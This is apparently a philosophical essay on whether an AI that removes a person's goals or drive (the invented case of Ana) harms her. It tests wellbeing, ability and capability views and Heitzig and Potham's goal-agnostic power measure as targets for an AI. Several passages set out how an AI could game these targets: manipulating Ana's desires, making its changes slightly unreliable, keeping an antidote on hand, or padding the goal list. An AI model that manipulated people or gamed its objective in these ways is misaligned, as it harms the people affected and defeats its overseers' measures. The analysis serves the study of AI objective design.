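Desire theorists often think that Nozick's machine is a problem only for hedonists, because most people want to live in touch with reality and plugging in would frustrate that desire. Bramble's (2016) survey article, *The Experience Machine*, questions whether they avoid the problem so easily. The encyclopedia article of the same title objects that a minority do want to plug in, and on the standard desire theory the machine would be good for them. An AI that can change desires could make everyone want to plug in.

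A desire theorist can object to loss of drive, because Ana still wants to see her friends and doesn't see them, however cheerful she feels. Goal removal leaves no such unmet desire, and there is a good reason not to count the desires she used to have. An accountant who at eight wanted to be an astronaut and hasn't thought about it since is no worse off for not becoming one. If Ana's old wish to repair the boat has disappeared in the same way, leaving the boat unrepaired doesn't hurt her.

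An obvious objection is that the accountant outgrew his wish, whereas an AI removed Ana's. Philosophers have long had a similar worry about adaptive preferences, which have shrunk to fit the options a person has, or those that others have led her to accept. Aesop's fox has one when he can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Many writers treat such preferences as an exception to the rule that what people prefer matters. Dorsey (2018) argues against this exception in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*. He takes no stand on whether the usual examples are problematic, but he thinks that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive.

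Two of Ana's neighbours make this plausible. One loses his boat in a storm, and within a year he no longer cares about boats. The other's boat is undamaged, but he stops caring too, for no apparent reason. Both now spend their evenings in chairs, equally content. Only the man who lost his boat has adapted to a smaller set of options, but it would be odd to pity him and not his neighbour. Some people also adapt well, such as a runner who ruins her knee and comes to love swimming.

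*In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) goes further and argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational. It proposes testing a preference by the person's own appraisal of it. Ana would probably pass this test after goal removal, because she has nothing against her evenings in the chair, but she would fail it after loss of drive.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, a reply to Dorsey's scepticism, traces the fault in some adaptive preferences to the person's reasoning. People change the meaning of the reasons behind the new preference, as if the fox still claimed to love sweet grapes but counted only the ones within reach as sweet. Ana hasn't made this error either, because the AI removed her desire without involving her reasons.

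So it is hard to find a fault in Ana's present desires, and this is the best part of the desire theorist's case. But Dorsey's argument doesn't show that goal removal is harmless. It rules out one explanation of the harm and leaves room for others, such as that somebody removed her goals without asking her.

### What a menu of evenings is worth

Kreps (1979) gave a precise model of the value of unused options in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. In it, a person chooses a set of options now, which economists call a menu, and picks one item from it later, much as people choose a restaurant before they know what they will feel like eating. His conditions include the following two.

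1. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it.
2. If adding some items to a menu brings no gain, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first one brings no gain either.

Kreps proved that a person whose ranking meets these conditions chooses as if she were unsure of her future tastes and valued each menu by its best item, averaged over those tastes:

value of menu M = Σ p(s) · max over x in M of u(x, s)

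Here s is a taste she might turn out to have, p(s) is the probability that she has it, and u(x, s) is what item x is worth to her if she does. The sum runs over all the tastes she might have.

Suppose that each evening Ana is equally likely to want any one of her four options, and that the one she wants is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. With all four open, she always gets what she wants, so the menu is worth 1. With only the chair, she gets what she wants one evening in four, so the menu is worth 0.25. A menu of friends and the boat is worth 0.5, more than either alone.

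Weighing options by how much the person values them is in some ways better than counting them. Three extra armchairs add nothing to the value of Ana's menu unless she would prefer one of them to the old chair under at least one of the tastes in the formula. Sen's bad, awful and gloomy options score less than his good, excellent and superb ones, because u measures how much the person values them. But the tastes in the formula are Ana's, and the AI can change them.

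| | All four open | Only the chair open | Cost of closing the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Goal removal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss of drive | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Comparison case | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

After goal removal Ana wants the chair every evening, so the chair alone is worth as much as all four options. She would lose nothing if the other three were removed, just as hedonists and desire theorists say. The 0.31 figure for loss of drive departs from Kreps's formula, which assumes that people take the best item on the menu. It adds the 25% of evenings when Ana wants the chair and gets it to the 6% when she goes out, assuming she wanted that outing on those evenings.

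A smaller menu can also be better for someone who has lost drive. A smoker who asks a friend to hide her cigarettes is choosing a smaller menu, which Kreps's first condition excludes. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended his model to allow for people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves. If having nowhere to sit were enough to get Ana going, locking away the chair would raise her score from 0.31 to 0.75. An AI whose rule was to keep every option open would refuse to lock it away.

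As a target for an AI, the formula has the defect that Berlin illustrated with the contented slave. If Ana had only the chair, removing her other goals would raise her score from 0.25 to 1, as much as opening three more doors would.

One could score her by the tastes she had before the AI intervened. She will now choose the chair every evening, which suits those tastes one evening in four, so she scores 0.25. Goal removal therefore lowers her score by 0.75. The score is the same whether the other doors are open or closed, so keeping them open makes up for none of the loss.

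Ana's score of 1 after goal removal is also an assumption. It means that an evening in the chair is worth as much to her now as an evening on the boat used to be, which Kreps's theorem can't establish. A taste that is half as likely but twice as strong produces the same ranking of menus, so the ranking doesn't show separately how likely she is to want something and how much she would want it. The economists Ahn and Sarver identify both by combining a person's choice of menu with her later choices from it, provided she correctly anticipates those later choices. Ana didn't anticipate goal removal, so her earlier choices can't show how she would have compared the two lives.

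Hedonists and desire theorists still have one reason to keep the other options available, since the change might wear off. If there is a 10% chance that Ana's old tastes will return, the chair alone is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.925, and the other three options add the remaining 0.075. Nehring (1999) connects the taste for flexibility with people's awareness that something unforeseen may change what they want. The reason to keep the options weakens as the AI gets better at making changes permanent.

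### Mistakes that nobody is left to notice

So far the only uncertainty has been about what Ana will want. Garnett's insurance argument, the main reply to the contentment view, is that a person can also be mistaken about what is good for her, and open options let her correct the mistake.

People often learn what they like by trying things. *Preference discovery* describes an online experiment in which participants chose among fictitious goods whose value to them the experimenters had fixed in advance. Participants started with guesses about these values and eventually learned most of them, but not all, because trying a new good meant giving up something else. They also tried fewer new goods as time went on. Someone who settles too early can therefore go on missing something better without knowing it. Ana no longer tries anything but the chair, so she has stopped learning what she likes.

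Suppose there is a 20% chance that a life spent entirely in the chair is bad for Ana in some way that her tastes don't register, so that it is worth 0 instead of 1. Suppose also that, if the AI had left her motives alone, she would have had a 50% chance of noticing and changing course in time. Keeping her options open would then add 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the average value of her life. Goal removal doesn't change the 20%, but it reduces the 50% to zero, because only Ana can use the options and she never will. Her life is now worth 0.8 on average whether or not her options stay open.

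Ana's contentment also stops being evidence that the chair is good for her. If she had tried it for a month before the AI intervened and enjoyed it, that would have been some reason to think it was good for her, since she might well have hated it. After goal removal, she will be content whether or not it is good for her, so the AI has removed one of the best checks on its own idea of a good life.

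A hedonist would reply that the 20% is made up. In the experiment, a good could be worth more than a participant thought because the experimenters had assigned it a value. Nobody has assigned Ana's chair a value apart from how it feels to sit in it, and it feels wonderful. If pleasure is all that is good for her, the only possible mistake is about what will please her. The AI could check her mood every evening and bring back her old desires if it fell. Then it wouldn't matter that Ana can't make a claim, because the AI would make it for her.

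This is a good answer to mistakes about pleasure, but the hedonist might be mistaken about hedonism, and then watching Ana's mood wouldn't help. The encyclopedia argues that nobody can be completely certain that pleasure is the only good, so if two lives are equally pleasant and one also has something else that might matter, it is irrational to turn that life down. It uses this argument to criticise experiments like Rowland's, since even a near-certain hedonist should choose reality for Boris if he would lose no pleasure. The argument also applies to Ana. All three interventions raise her mood equally, so a hedonist with any doubt should choose the comparison case, in which she keeps her goals and her drive.

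Whether the hedonist agrees to avoid goal removal depends on how much pleasure Ana would lose as a result. Suppose he is 95% sure of his theory and thinks that, if he is wrong, goal removal destroys half the value of her life. If he can compare what is at stake on the two theories at all, he should accept a loss of up to roughly 2.5% of her pleasure to avoid goal removal, and choose goal removal if the loss would be greater. The philosopher David Pearce thinks that moods can rise without dulling people's motives, in which case avoiding goal removal may not reduce her pleasure at all.

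Suppose the change is permanent, the AI never misjudges Ana's mood, and nothing else would please her as much. The hedonist thinks she is as well off as she could be. The desire theorist agrees if only her present desires count, but may disagree if the desires she had before the AI intervened also count. Critics of both views think a person can be wrong about her own good in ways that never show up in what she feels or wants, and that Ana once had some chance of discovering such a mistake. Asking her wouldn't settle the disagreement, because she would give the same contented answer whoever was right.

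## The view that a real ability includes being able to want and to try

The first two views disagree about whether Ana's option to visit her friends is worth anything if she never uses it, but both assume that she still has it. On both views, she can visit them whenever she likes because they live where they always did and the bus still runs. A third view holds that someone who can't want to go out, or can't get herself to start, isn't able to go out, and that an AI that leaves her in this state has taken away the option.

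### If she tried, she would

The classic philosophical account of ability says that Ana can still see her friends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on abilities, calls this account the conditional analysis:

S has the ability to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

On one account of ability, a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. According to Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), David Hume proposed an account of this kind in 1748, and it was popular among analytic philosophers until J. L. Austin and Keith Lehrer criticised it in the 1960s. Its defenders mostly wanted to show that people could have acted otherwise even if the past determines everything they do. It is also attractive because it explains ability without using the word "can" and gives the expected answer in most ordinary cases. For example, it implies that Sen's fasting man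 can eat, because he would if he tried, and that the starving man can't.

The definition of an open option has the same form, so the analysis says yes to Ana in all three cases.

### The red sugar balls

Lehrer's *Cans without Ifs* (1968) contains the best-known counterexample. Lehrer imagines that somebody offers him a bowl of candy containing small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, so he doesn't choose one. If he had chosen one, he would have taken it. But, he writes, "not so choosing, I am utterly unable to touch one." The conditional analysis implies that he can take the candy, which seems wrong. The encyclopedia concludes that a psychological shortcoming can undermine an ability as much as an external obstacle can.

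Asking what he would do "if he tried" leaves out what is wrong with him. Likewise, asking how Ana's evening would go if she tried, after she has lost her drive, skips the step at which she fails.

Goal removal fits the example less well. Horror keeps Lehrer's man away from the candy, but Ana faces no such obstacle. She has no interest in her boat, as most people have no interest in most things. Anyone who extends Lehrer's verdict to her has to say that lacking a desire can make a person unable to act, as horror does.

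Harry Frankfurt described people who can't bring themselves to will something although they aren't ill. His examples include Martin Luther, who supposedly said that he could do no other (*The Importance of What We Care About*, 1982). Luther knew how to recant, but couldn't bring himself to do it. Frankfurt calls this volitional necessity. He contrasts Luther with an addict, who gives in because his will is too weak to resist. Luther doesn't want to overcome what holds him back, or to become someone who would. Frankfurt's later essay *On the Necessity of Ideals* describes a mother who decides it would be best to give up her child for adoption, but finds when the moment comes that she can't.

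So being unable to will something can show what a person cares about most, and an AI that treated every such case as damage would try to make Luther able to recant. Loss of drive is more like the addict's case, because Ana would gladly overcome whatever keeps her in the chair. Goal removal is harder to classify. Like Luther, Ana doesn't want her will to be different. But he couldn't recant because he cared so much about something, while she stays in because she has stopped caring about her friends, her boat and her studies.

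### Changing the condition

The problem is the condition "if she tried", so several philosophers have replaced it or added to it. Their versions lead to different answers about Ana.

Donald Davidson's version of the test uses desires and beliefs instead of trying. Roughly, a person can do something intentionally if she does it whenever she has desires and beliefs that make it the rational thing to do. After loss of drive, Ana wants to see her friends and knows which bus to take but doesn't go, so by this test she can't. After goal removal she lacks the desire, but she would go if she had it, so she can. According to the encyclopedia, Davidson's version still wrongly implies that Lehrer's man can eat the candy, because he would eat it if he wanted it, even though he is incapable of wanting it.

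On a simplified version of Romy Jaster's "success view", a person has an ability if she succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to act. After loss of drive, Ana means to see her friends on 25% of evenings and sees them on 2%. If she meant to go on every evening she saw them, she succeeds on 8% of the evenings she means to go, which is low for a trip that only takes a bus ride. After goal removal she never means to go, but she would succeed in every possible situation in which she did.

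The 2020 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains that Christopher Peacocke kept the original condition and added that the person's trying must be a "close" possibility. A possibility is distant if we can reasonably rely on its not happening. For example, the possibility of toxic fumes entering a train carriage is distant if the carriage is well insulated, but close if only a lucky arrangement of luggage is blocking the fumes. Lehrer's man is so averse to the candy that we can rely on his not trying to take it, so on this view he is unable to take it.

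This reverses the answers about Ana. After goal removal, she can't see her friends, because the AI has made sure she will never try to and can rely on that. After loss of drive, she can see them, because she still gets out to do so about seven times a year and nobody could rely on her staying in. The table covers whether Ana can see her friends and whether her invented brother Leo, who has disliked boats since childhood but is capable of sanding a hull, can repair a boat.

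| Test | Ana, goal removal | Ana, loss of drive | Leo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would succeed if she or he tried | can | can | can |
| Davidson: would do it, given the desire and beliefs | can | can't | can |
| Jaster: usually succeeds when intending to | can | can't | can |
| Peacocke: would succeed, and might well try | can't | can | can't |

Peacocke's test is the only one of these that detects goal removal. But by the same test, Leo can't repair a boat, and a man who fasts on principle would be unable to eat.

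The encyclopedia raises another problem for this view. Suppose someone's aversion to red candy is a passing and unpredictable mood. While it lasts she can't touch the candy, yet her trying to is a close possibility, because the mood might lift at any moment. Similarly, if the removal of Ana's goal might wear off any day, she would count as able to see her friends even on evenings when it hadn't. An AI could pass the test by making its changes slightly unreliable.

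Other repairs don't explain when a person's psychology makes an action unavailable. Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues propose that a person can do something if some "practically available" action would lead to it if she tried that action. On this view, Ana can see her friends even if she can't get herself out of the door, as long as she can message a friend and ask to be fetched. But the encyclopedia points out that the proposal doesn't say why choosing a candy is available to most people and not to Lehrer's man. David Lewis, in work published after his death, suggested roughly that a person can do something if a simple action would amount to doing it and there is no obstacle to the simple action. For Ana the simple action might be standing up, which leaves open whether a missing desire or a lack of drive is an obstacle.

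Some philosophers treat abilities as dispositions, like fragility. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if struck. On this account, Ana may still have the ability to go out, and her loss of drive stops it from showing, which fits the impression that she is as good with people as ever. Randolph Clarke objects that if something prevents a person from acting, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to her, then it isn't up to her whether she uses the capacity. He means things that would stop her even if she tried, but his point also seems to hold for something that stops her from trying. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, conclude that these accounts share some of the conditional analysis's problems.

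### Bill's rubbish

The political philosopher David Estlund argues that someone who can't bring herself to do something may still be able to do it. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), he asks whether it counts against a theory of justice that people will never be motivated to live up to it. He defines people as able to do something exactly when they would usually succeed if they tried and kept trying.

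Estlund's main example is Bill, who dumps his household garbage by the side of the road. Bill has no phobia, compulsion or illness. He is so selfish that he can't thoroughly will to take the garbage to the dump, though he wishes he had more willpower. If this made him unable to stop dumping his garbage, he would have no duty to stop, assuming that "ought" implies "can". Estlund thinks it would be silly of Bill to claim this, and concludes that Bill is able to stop. Bill's excuse would be no better if everyone in the world shared it.

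The condition that a person keeps trying matters for Ana. Suppose that after losing her drive she puts on her coat, stands in the hall for a minute and goes back to her chair. She tried, but she failed by giving up, so by Estlund's test she can still see her friends.

Estlund takes no stand on what he calls clinical cases, such as addictions, phobias and compulsions, though he allows that some of them might cancel a duty. Lehrer's aversion is one of these cases. Loss of drive very probably is too, since its closest counterpart is a condition in which patients seldom start actions on their own. So Estlund's argument doesn't show that Ana can go out after loss of drive, even though his definition implies that she can. Goal removal is less clear, partly because the clinical category is vague, as Estlund admits. After it, Ana's mind works much like that of anyone with few interests, which makes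 her resemble Bill. But she got that way because something altered her brain, which sounds clinical.

He also discusses people who can't bring themselves to walk onto a glass bridge high above a canyon, even to save lives. He thinks their fear may excuse them without showing that they had no duty to cross. This allows a middle position on Ana, that she could visit a sick friend and ought to, but isn't to blame for staying in because of what the AI did to her.

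David Wiens replied in *Motivational limitations on the demands of justice* (2016) that, even on Estlund's own account of ability, a lack of motivation can limit what justice demands if the person has tried in good faith to overcome it and failed. Estlund's test can be applied to the motive as well as to the action. Suppose Ana tries to recover her drive by seeing a doctor and setting alarms, and she doesn't give up but still fails. By Estlund's test, she is unable to recover it.

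Estlund answered that people who make no effort, or who abandon it, may still be able to act even if they can't bring themselves to. He also claimed that the view he opposes assumes a conditional account of ability, a claim Wiens (2016) took up in *Rejoinder to Estlund*. Someone who agrees with Lehrer needn't assume such an account, since Lehrer's man never tries and so never fails.

Nicholas Southwood, in *Does "Ought" Imply "Feasible"?* (2016), sees some truth in both sides. It seems unrealistic to demand what people's entrenched faults will never let them do, but it also seems too lenient to drop the demand because of those faults. Berg (2022), in *Which Limitations Block Requirements?*, goes further and argues against Estlund that ordinary motivational limits can be genuine inabilities, and that no principled line separates them from limits on what people can understand or work out. Her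 argument is about justice, but the Lotus-eaters raise the same difficulty. If the lotus made Odysseus's men forget the way to the ships, nearly everyone would say that it took away an ability. It would be strange if the same drug took away no ability when it made them stop caring about the ships.

Whoever is right about Bill, his case may not settle Ana's. People insist that Bill can take out his garbage because he would otherwise escape a duty. Ana has no duty to repair her boat, so saying that she can't repair it doesn't excuse her from anything, while saying that she can would excuse the AI.

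### Having opportunities and being in control

In *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979), the philosopher Charles Taylor distinguished two concepts of freedom. On an opportunity-concept, people are free to the extent that they have options, whether or not they use them. On an exercise-concept, they are free to the extent that they direct their own lives. Taylor mentions a man whose spite makes him endanger his most important relationships, and another whose unreasoning fear keeps him out of the career he truly wants. Removing external obstacles wouldn't make either man freer in any sense that matters.

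Taylor's argument clearly applies to loss of drive, because Ana still has her purposes and something inside her frustrates them, as with the frightened man. After goal removal, though, her conduct matches her purposes. Taylor thinks people can be wrong about what they most want, so he wouldn't have to accept her word that she is content. But to call her unfree, he would have to say that her real purposes still include repairing the boat, although she no longer has any wish to. Berlin distrusted positive liberty partly because it lets other people declare what someone's real purposes are, and here the AI would be declaring them.

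The capability approach also counts people's inner state as part of what they are able to do. Nussbaum calls states of the person, such as trained skills, health, personality traits and emotional capacities, internal capabilities. Together with the right social, political and economic conditions, they make up combined capabilities, which are real opportunities. Her running example is Vasanti, a woman in Gujarat, whose internal capabilities include her skill at sewing, her new self-confidence and her freedom from an earlier fear. So for Nussbaum, a woman who is too frightened to do something lacks the combined capability to do it, even if nothing external stops her. It would be odd to count fear but not the inability to get started, so loss of drive very plausibly takes away a capability too.

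Whether removing a goal also removes an ability depends on how thorough the removal is. If the AI removed Ana's wish to see these particular friends and left her as capable of affection as before, her emotional capacities are intact. If it left her unable to become attached to anybody, she has lost one of the capabilities Nussbaum counts as central. The AI would find it hard to tell which had happened by watching her, because she spends every evening in the chair either way. Nussbaum remarks that in practice we usually have to infer a capability from seeing people use it.

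An AI with this target might also take over Ana's decisions. Robeyns (2016), in *Capabilitarianism*, says that putting capabilities before functionings assumes that people can make choices for themselves. When someone can't, she says, we should support them in choosing or have a steward choose for them. This is sensible advice about people with severe cognitive disabilities, but an AI that had damaged Ana's drive could cite the damage as its reason for making her choices.

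Begon (2017), in *Capabilities for All?*, shows a problem with making desire part of a capability. Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction. A celibate monk has this capability because he understands the opportunity and turns it down. An asexual person, who feels no sexual desire, can perform the same acts as anyone else, but in Begon's view they can't give her sexual satisfaction, so she lacks the capability as long as she is asexual. By this reasoning, Ana has lost a capability after goal removal. She could still go to dinner at her friends' house, but she couldn't get from it what she used to.

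Begon's reasoning thus counts goal removal as a loss, but it also implies that asexual people lack something. Many of them think they live perfectly good lives and find the offer of a cure insulting if the reason given is that a dignified life requires sexual satisfaction. Begon therefore recommends redefining a capability as an opportunity to control an important area of one's life, such as health or relationships, whatever one then does with it. A misanthrope who sees no value in company can still value deciding how much of it to have.

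On this definition, loss of drive is a serious harm, because control includes the power to achieve the functionings one prefers, and Ana can't get herself to pursue them. After goal removal, by contrast, she achieves exactly what she prefers. Control also includes forming one's own idea of a good life, and the AI did interfere with that. But Begon allows people to use their control to choose a life in which they rarely exercise it, and doesn't require them to stay autonomous. Someone who met Ana a year later would find her in control of quiet evenings that suit her, and would notice the interference only by learning how she came to have them.

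### Leo's dislike of boats

If a real ability includes being able to want, defenders of the view have to explain why Leo's dislike of boats doesn't make him unable to go on one. One answer is that a good enough reason can overcome a dislike. Estlund notes that what people can bring themselves to do often depends on threats and incentives. Leo would climb aboard to pull a child out of the water, whereas Lehrer's man, if he is as unable as Lehrer says, wouldn't touch the candy for any sum of money. We could test Ana after goal removal by asking whether she would go out if a friend rang in tears. If she wouldn't, the AI has removed much more than her taste for company. If she would, the AI passes the test, even though she spends every evening in her chair unless there is an emergency.

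Another answer is that Leo could come to like boats if he sincerely tried. He might, but people often fail to acquire a taste for opera or olives after many sincere attempts, and nobody thinks they are damaged. If Ana tried to like her boat again and failed, she would be in the same position. And like most people without a taste for something, she wouldn't try.

It would be better to ask whether someone has the general capacity to form desires. Leo, the fasting man and Begon's asexual people all have it, though each lacks a particular interest or has a strong reason not to act on one. An AI that flattened Ana's interest in everything would take this capacity away, and the view could count that as a loss of ability without treating anyone's settled dislike as an inability. Loss of drive would also be objectionable on this view, because it takes away the capacity to try.

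This works better as a target for an AI than Peacocke's test, which would reward an AI for making the fasting man waver, since his eating would then become a close possibility. But it still allows an AI to remove Ana's wishes one at a time. If the AI removes her wish for the boat this year and her wish to see her friends the next, she can still form new desires but has fewer of the old ones. She and Leo could then both be uninterested in boats and able to take up something else, so no test of what they can want or try would tell them apart.

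## Measuring what a person could achieve for each goal she might have

Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power without needing to know which goals she actually has. Their AI takes a list of goals that a person might have, predicts how she would behave if she had each one, and combines her chances of success into one score. Because the score depends on how she would behave, it can fall when she loses her drive, whereas channel capacity doesn't. They published a first version of this work in August 2025 and a revised theory paper in August 2026.

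### From goals to bits

A goal here is the set of world states in which Ana has achieved it. For example, the goal of seeing friends is the set of states in which she is with them. The AI has a world model, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions each person can take and the probability of each next state. It also has a model of goal-conditioned behaviour, which predicts what Ana would do for each goal she might have, including goals she doesn't have now.

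From these the AI calculates C, Ana's discounted chance of reaching a goal from where she is:

- C = 1 if she has already reached it.
- C = γ × the average of C over the states that may come next, if she hasn't reached it yet.
- C = 0 if everything has come to an end without her reaching it.

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes a goal count for less the longer it takes. With γ at 0.99, a goal that she would certainly reach in ten steps has a C of about 0.90. Her individual power is then

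I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list. The exponent ζ (zeta) is a number above 1, and the authors suggest 2.

Ana's list has four goals, one for each kind of evening, and she would succeed at any of them. Leaving the discount aside, C is 1 for each goal, so the sum of the squares is 4 and her power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If her success at each goal instead depended on a coin toss, each C would be 0.5 and its square 0.25. The sum would be 1 and her power 0 bits, the same as if she were certain to achieve one goal and could not achieve the other three.

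The reason given for setting ζ to 2 is symmetry. If Ana can bring about any of four outcomes for certain, her power is 2 bits. If the same outcome happens whatever she does, it is 0. If dice choose among the four whatever she does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) × 2 bits. The proposal is that this should be as far below zero as full control is above it, which requires ζ = 2. Symmetry is a weak reason for choosing a number that would guide an AI, though little in Ana's case depends on it.

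### What the axioms buy

The paper derives most of the formula from conditions it proposes for any such measure. Six of them concern C. It may depend only on the probabilities of what happens from now on. It is 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach, and 1 exactly when she has reached it. In between, it depends only on the values C might take at the next step and rises continuously with them. A possibility that two situations share doesn't affect which of them is better.

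These conditions give the AI a number that it can compute backwards, step by step, without any opinion about what the goals mean. They don't fully determine the formula. The authors say that stricter conditions would be hard to defend, and that it seemed more honest to pick the simplest form that fits, the discounted chance. Because one condition is that only the future matters, how Ana came to be the way she is doesn't affect her score unless it changes what will happen next.

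Seven more conditions govern how the AI combines the values of C into individual power.

| Condition | What it buys |
|---|---|
| Only the values of C matter, not which goals they belong to | The AI needs no view on whether friends matter more than boats |
| Power rises continuously with each C | Every improvement counts, and a tiny change never causes a jump |
| A goal with the same C in two situations doesn't affect which gives more power | The score is a sum with one term per goal |
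| Adding a goal she can't reach changes nothing | Padding the list with impossible goals is useless |
| Moving chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | Two certainties beat four coin tosses |
| Discounting every C by the same factor leaves rankings as they were | Each term is C to a fixed power ζ, which has to be above 1 |
| Power over independent parts of life adds up | The logarithm: four evenings (2 bits) and two breakfasts (1 bit) make eight combinations (3 bits) |

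The condition about moving chance is the most debatable. It reverses the usual egalitarian rule that moving something from the better-off to the worse-off is an improvement. When Ana's evenings depend on coin tosses, she has 0 bits. An AI that made two of those evenings certain and the other two impossible would raise her to 1 bit. So under this measure, an AI may close some options if doing so makes the remaining ones more dependable.

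Under the first condition, all goals count alike, so a master can't raise the score of Berlin's slave by changing what the slave wants. The same condition is why the measure has trouble with Ana.

### Habit, mistakes and lost drive

In 2025 the authors called their measure ICCEA power, short for informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous power, because it allows for people's ignorance and mistakes. Their model of a person mixes two ways of acting:

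behaviour = ν × habit + (1 − ν) × deliberate choice

Here ν is the probability that she acts out of habit, following a default that may reflect social norms. When she chooses deliberately, she picks better actions more often than worse ones, to a degree set by β. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is very large she nearly always chooses the best action. The model also assumes that she expects the AI to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham admit that this isn't realistic, but they chose it because it gives the AI a reason to make promises people can rely on. The 2026 paper takes the model of behaviour as given and includes the habit formula as an example in an appendix.

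Allowing for mistakes changes how many options the AI would give Ana. Suppose each option on a menu achieves a different goal, and β and ζ are both 2. Ana then has the most power with about six options, and she has less with twenty than with four because she picks the wrong one so often. An AI that maximised channel capacity would instead give her as many options as it could.

This model describes loss of drive well. On the figures used so far, Ana gets to her friends on about 8% of the evenings when she means to, or roughly one in ten. Suppose she stays in the chair out of habit nine times in ten and otherwise does what her goal requires. Her chance of reaching each of the three outings is then 0.1, and her chance of staying in the chair when that is her goal is 1. The sum of the squared chances is 3 × 0.01 + 1 = 1.03, so her power is log₂ 1.03, or about 0.04 bits.

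She has lost nearly all of her 2 bits, although her friends, boat and books are still there. With ζ close to 1 she would still have lost most of them, keeping about 0.38 bits. If she managed half of her outings, she would have 0.81 bits at ζ = 2. Channel capacity would be 2 bits in all these cases.

The AI also couldn't make up for Ana's loss of drive by helping somebody else. To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham add up 2^(−ξI) over everyone and try to keep the total low, where ξ measures how strongly they want to protect the weakest. With ξ = 1 and 2 bits of power each, Ana and Leo contribute 0.25 each, for a total of 0.5. After Ana loses her drive, her term rises to 0.97. Even unlimited power for Leo would only reduce his term to zero, leaving the total at 0.97, much worse than before.

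So an AI that aimed at human power, or had to keep it from falling, would have a strong reason not to cause loss of drive, and a reason to cure it. In the model, ν and β may vary with the state of the world, and according to the paper this would lead the AI to favour states in which people think more clearly. The AI might take this too far. Suppose Ana has lunch with her mother every Sunday without thinking about it. In the model, this habit lowers her chance of achieving every other goal she might have on a Sunday, so an AI that weakened the habit would raise her score. A stimulant that made her pursue everything more doggedly would raise it too.

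### What the AI has to know about Ana

Ana's score falls from 2 bits to 0.04 only if the world model includes her motivational state. If the model's states record only where Ana, her boat and her friends are, the AI's intervention doesn't change them, so the model predicts the same behaviour and her score stays at 2 bits. In the paper's setup, human behaviour depends on the AI's past conduct only through the state of the world, so what the AI does to Ana affects her score only if it changes that state. In the 2025 training procedure, the AI first learns a model of people, then freezes it while working out its own policy. If it later found a new way to make people listless, the frozen model might still predict Ana's earlier behaviour.

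Watching Ana's evenings wouldn't be enough to correct the mistake. After loss of drive she stays in 94% of the time, which fits a woman who wants to go out and can't get started, whose power is 0.04 bits, as well as it fits one who prefers her chair and would go out if she felt like it, whose power is 2 bits. To tell them apart, the AI needs to know how often she wanted to go out, and as designed it forms no beliefs about that. If it were allowed to ask her, it would be learning about her actual goals, which the design was meant to make unnecessary.

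The list of goals matters just as much. Suppose we replace "staying in the chair" with fifty goals, one for each television programme Ana could watch from it. Before the intervention she can achieve 53 goals for certain, which is 5.73 bits. After loss of drive she can still watch any of the fifty programmes, and the sum is 50.03, or 5.64 bits. Losing her friends, her boat and her studies now lowers the measure by less than a tenth of a bit.

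In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham discuss the distortion that arises when a list has many variations of one goal and few of another, and say that it also leaves room for manipulation. They consider avoiding the choice of which goals to list by making every possible state of the world a goal. Somebody would still have to decide how finely the world model divides up states, and a fine division could again count the fifty programmes as separate goals.

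### Why removed goals cost nothing

After goal removal, Ana still has 2 bits. She no longer wants to see her friends, but if she did, she would get on the bus and arrive. Each C is still 1, and the formula doesn't include the goals she actually has. A better world model wouldn't change this, because the AI already predicts correctly that she would succeed if she had the goal.

In a worked example in the 2025 supplement, an AI using this measure can give someone a pill that would put her into a permanent coma, in which the only goal she could achieve is staying alive. Awake, she can achieve the equivalent of 100 goals with certainty. If the AI discounts the future by a factor of 0.99 per step, it will provide the pill only if her chance of taking it at each step is below about one in a million. But the same AI would have no reason to withhold a pill that left her able to achieve all 100 goals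 and removed her interest in 99 of them.

Adding Ana's own motives to the list of goals would make this loss measurable. A goal can be any set of states, so if the world model includes her motives, "still caring about my friends next spring" can be a goal. Suppose she can reach any of the four kinds of evening and, in each case, either keep her interest in going out or let it lapse. That makes eight combinations, or 3 bits. Permanently removing her interest eliminates four of them and leaves 2 bits.

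But the AI can avoid the loss by keeping an antidote in the bathroom cabinet. If Ana wanted her old interests back, she would take it and they would return, so all eight combinations stay open and she keeps her 3 bits. She will never want them back, but this doesn't affect her score, for the same reason as before. The longer list is still useful, but it protects her only against changes she couldn't undo if she wanted to, so the lotus could pass the test if it came with a remedy.

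An AI whose only aim is human power would have no reason to remove people's goals deliberately, but it might do so as a side effect. Suppose Ana would reach each of her four goals with a chance of 0.9, which gives her a power of log₂ 3.24, or 1.70 bits. A drug that made her perfectly reliable at reaching any of them, but also removed her interest in everything except the chair, would raise her power to 2 bits, and the AI would count this as a clear improvement.

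The paper recommends that the AI maximise power only softly, choosing better actions more often but not always the best one, because the measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power. This limits the damage from an AI that pushes the measure too hard, but not from one that changes Ana to make her happier.

### Weighting the goals she is likely to have

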